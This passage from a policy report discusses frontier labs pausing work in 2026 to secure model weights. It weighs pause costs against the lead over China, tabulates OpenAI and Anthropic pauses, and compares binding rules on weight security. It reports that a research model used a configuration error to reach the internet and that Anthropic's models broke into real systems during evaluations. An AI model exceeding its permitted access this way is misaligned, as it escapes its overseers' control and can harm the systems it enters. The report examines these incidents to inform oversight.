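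Protecting the lead over China doesn't by itself justify a three-month wait, even though a theft would give away the lead all at once. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind. Waiting in the example above cut the chance of theft by four percentage points, so it saved about eight days of lead on average (4% of six and a half months). Even a two-week pause would have to cut the chance of theft by seven points to make up for the lost time. A lab with forgotten copies and open supplier accounts might achieve that, but a well-defended one probably couldn't. The case for a longer wait has to rest on preventing other harms, such as criminals or a hostile state running a dangerous model without safeguards.

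A better reply is that the lead doesn't depend on speed alone. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, whose developers couldn't keep up without American help. Tighter chip controls might therefore regain more time than a short pause would lose. But governments make that decision, and the controls wouldn't hold back a lab's American rivals, who may be only weeks behind.

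Coordinated slowing would address the problem of those rivals, since nobody loses ground if everyone slows down together. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. The mechanism may need government permission to be lawful, because competition law can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back products. To make it verifiable, each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped. It would also need to include Chinese developers to be effective, because an agreement without them would not answer Sacks's objection. Companies that are already ahead have a commercial interest in keeping their positions, which is a good reason to have someone else design the rules.

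A single lab can fairly easily justify pausing for a few weeks to finish quick measures, particularly if the pause affects only the most dangerous work. Pausing for several years to reach SL5 is harder to justify, because rivals would overtake the lab long before it finished, and it would then have little worth stealing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

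| When | Company | What it stopped or moved | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | All changes to its main reinforcement-learning tasks | After about a month |
| From April | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers, some researchers and most new product features | As each team met set criteria, mostly by early summer |
| After the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After two weeks |
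| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that didn't meet new security requirements | Piece by piece |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Mostly by 31 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |

OpenAI halted the Astra work one day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new requirements that include better protection and encryption of the weights, restricted network access, and isolated test environments. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. This was sensible, because pausing safety research would delay the work that makes the next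 model less dangerous.

OpenAI wrote that the halt brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted once the requirements were in place, but the company had set those requirements itself and decided when it had met them. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI had to pause again. The incident shows that the August work had left gaps and that a lab needs someone else to check its decision to restart, though it doesn't show that the restarted run was unsafe.

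Anthropic moved its engineers before its own incidents came to light. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The engineers then worked on measures this report places early, such as blocking outbound traffic by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights. The exit criteria are worth copying because they keep a temporary effort from ending just because people get impatient.

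Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that its models broke into real systems during these evaluations. The company had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning to be smaller than OpenAI's, but neither company has published enough to compare the two pauses properly.

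Nearly all of these pauses were about controlling AI agents. The pauses show that a frontier lab can stop valuable work for several weeks and survive. Most of them followed a visible incident, although Anthropic acted in April without waiting for one. The theft of a model might not cause a visible incident, which would leave a lab with nothing to react to.

OpenAI was still holding back work in the autumn, including GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

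### What binds a lab

None of these pauses followed from an order by a regulator. The labs' own policies and several laws do mention the security of weights, but in very different detail:

| Rule | What it requires for weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Security matched to risk, with public goals for improvement | The company can rewrite it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Stronger security during development for "Critical" models | The company can rewrite it |
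| EU Code of Practice | A register of all copies, strong encryption, hardened interfaces and checks on insiders | Companies choose whether to sign |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the company secures unreleased weights | No minimum standard |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short, but version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now publishes goals and risk reports instead. These give outsiders more to examine, but missing a goal doesn't automatically trigger a pause.

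OpenAI moved in the other direction, at least in its public statements. After the Hugging Face break-in, it announced that it would extend its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The paper calls full safety cases, like those in aviation, an aspiration. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules, and the proposal is not binding until that framework exists.

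The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in 2025. Under the Code, they are expected to name the attackers they intend to stop. Its measures for protecting unreleased weights include 256-bit encryption and, where appropriate, confidential computing. The Code also includes outside security reviews and red-teaming, but companies may choose other measures that achieve the same goals.

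California's law is much less specific. Large developers have to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could quietly copy a model without triggering that part of the definition. The EU code expects a report within days of a serious breach in which weights leave the company. A lab can meet that deadline only if it can tell from its logs that something left.
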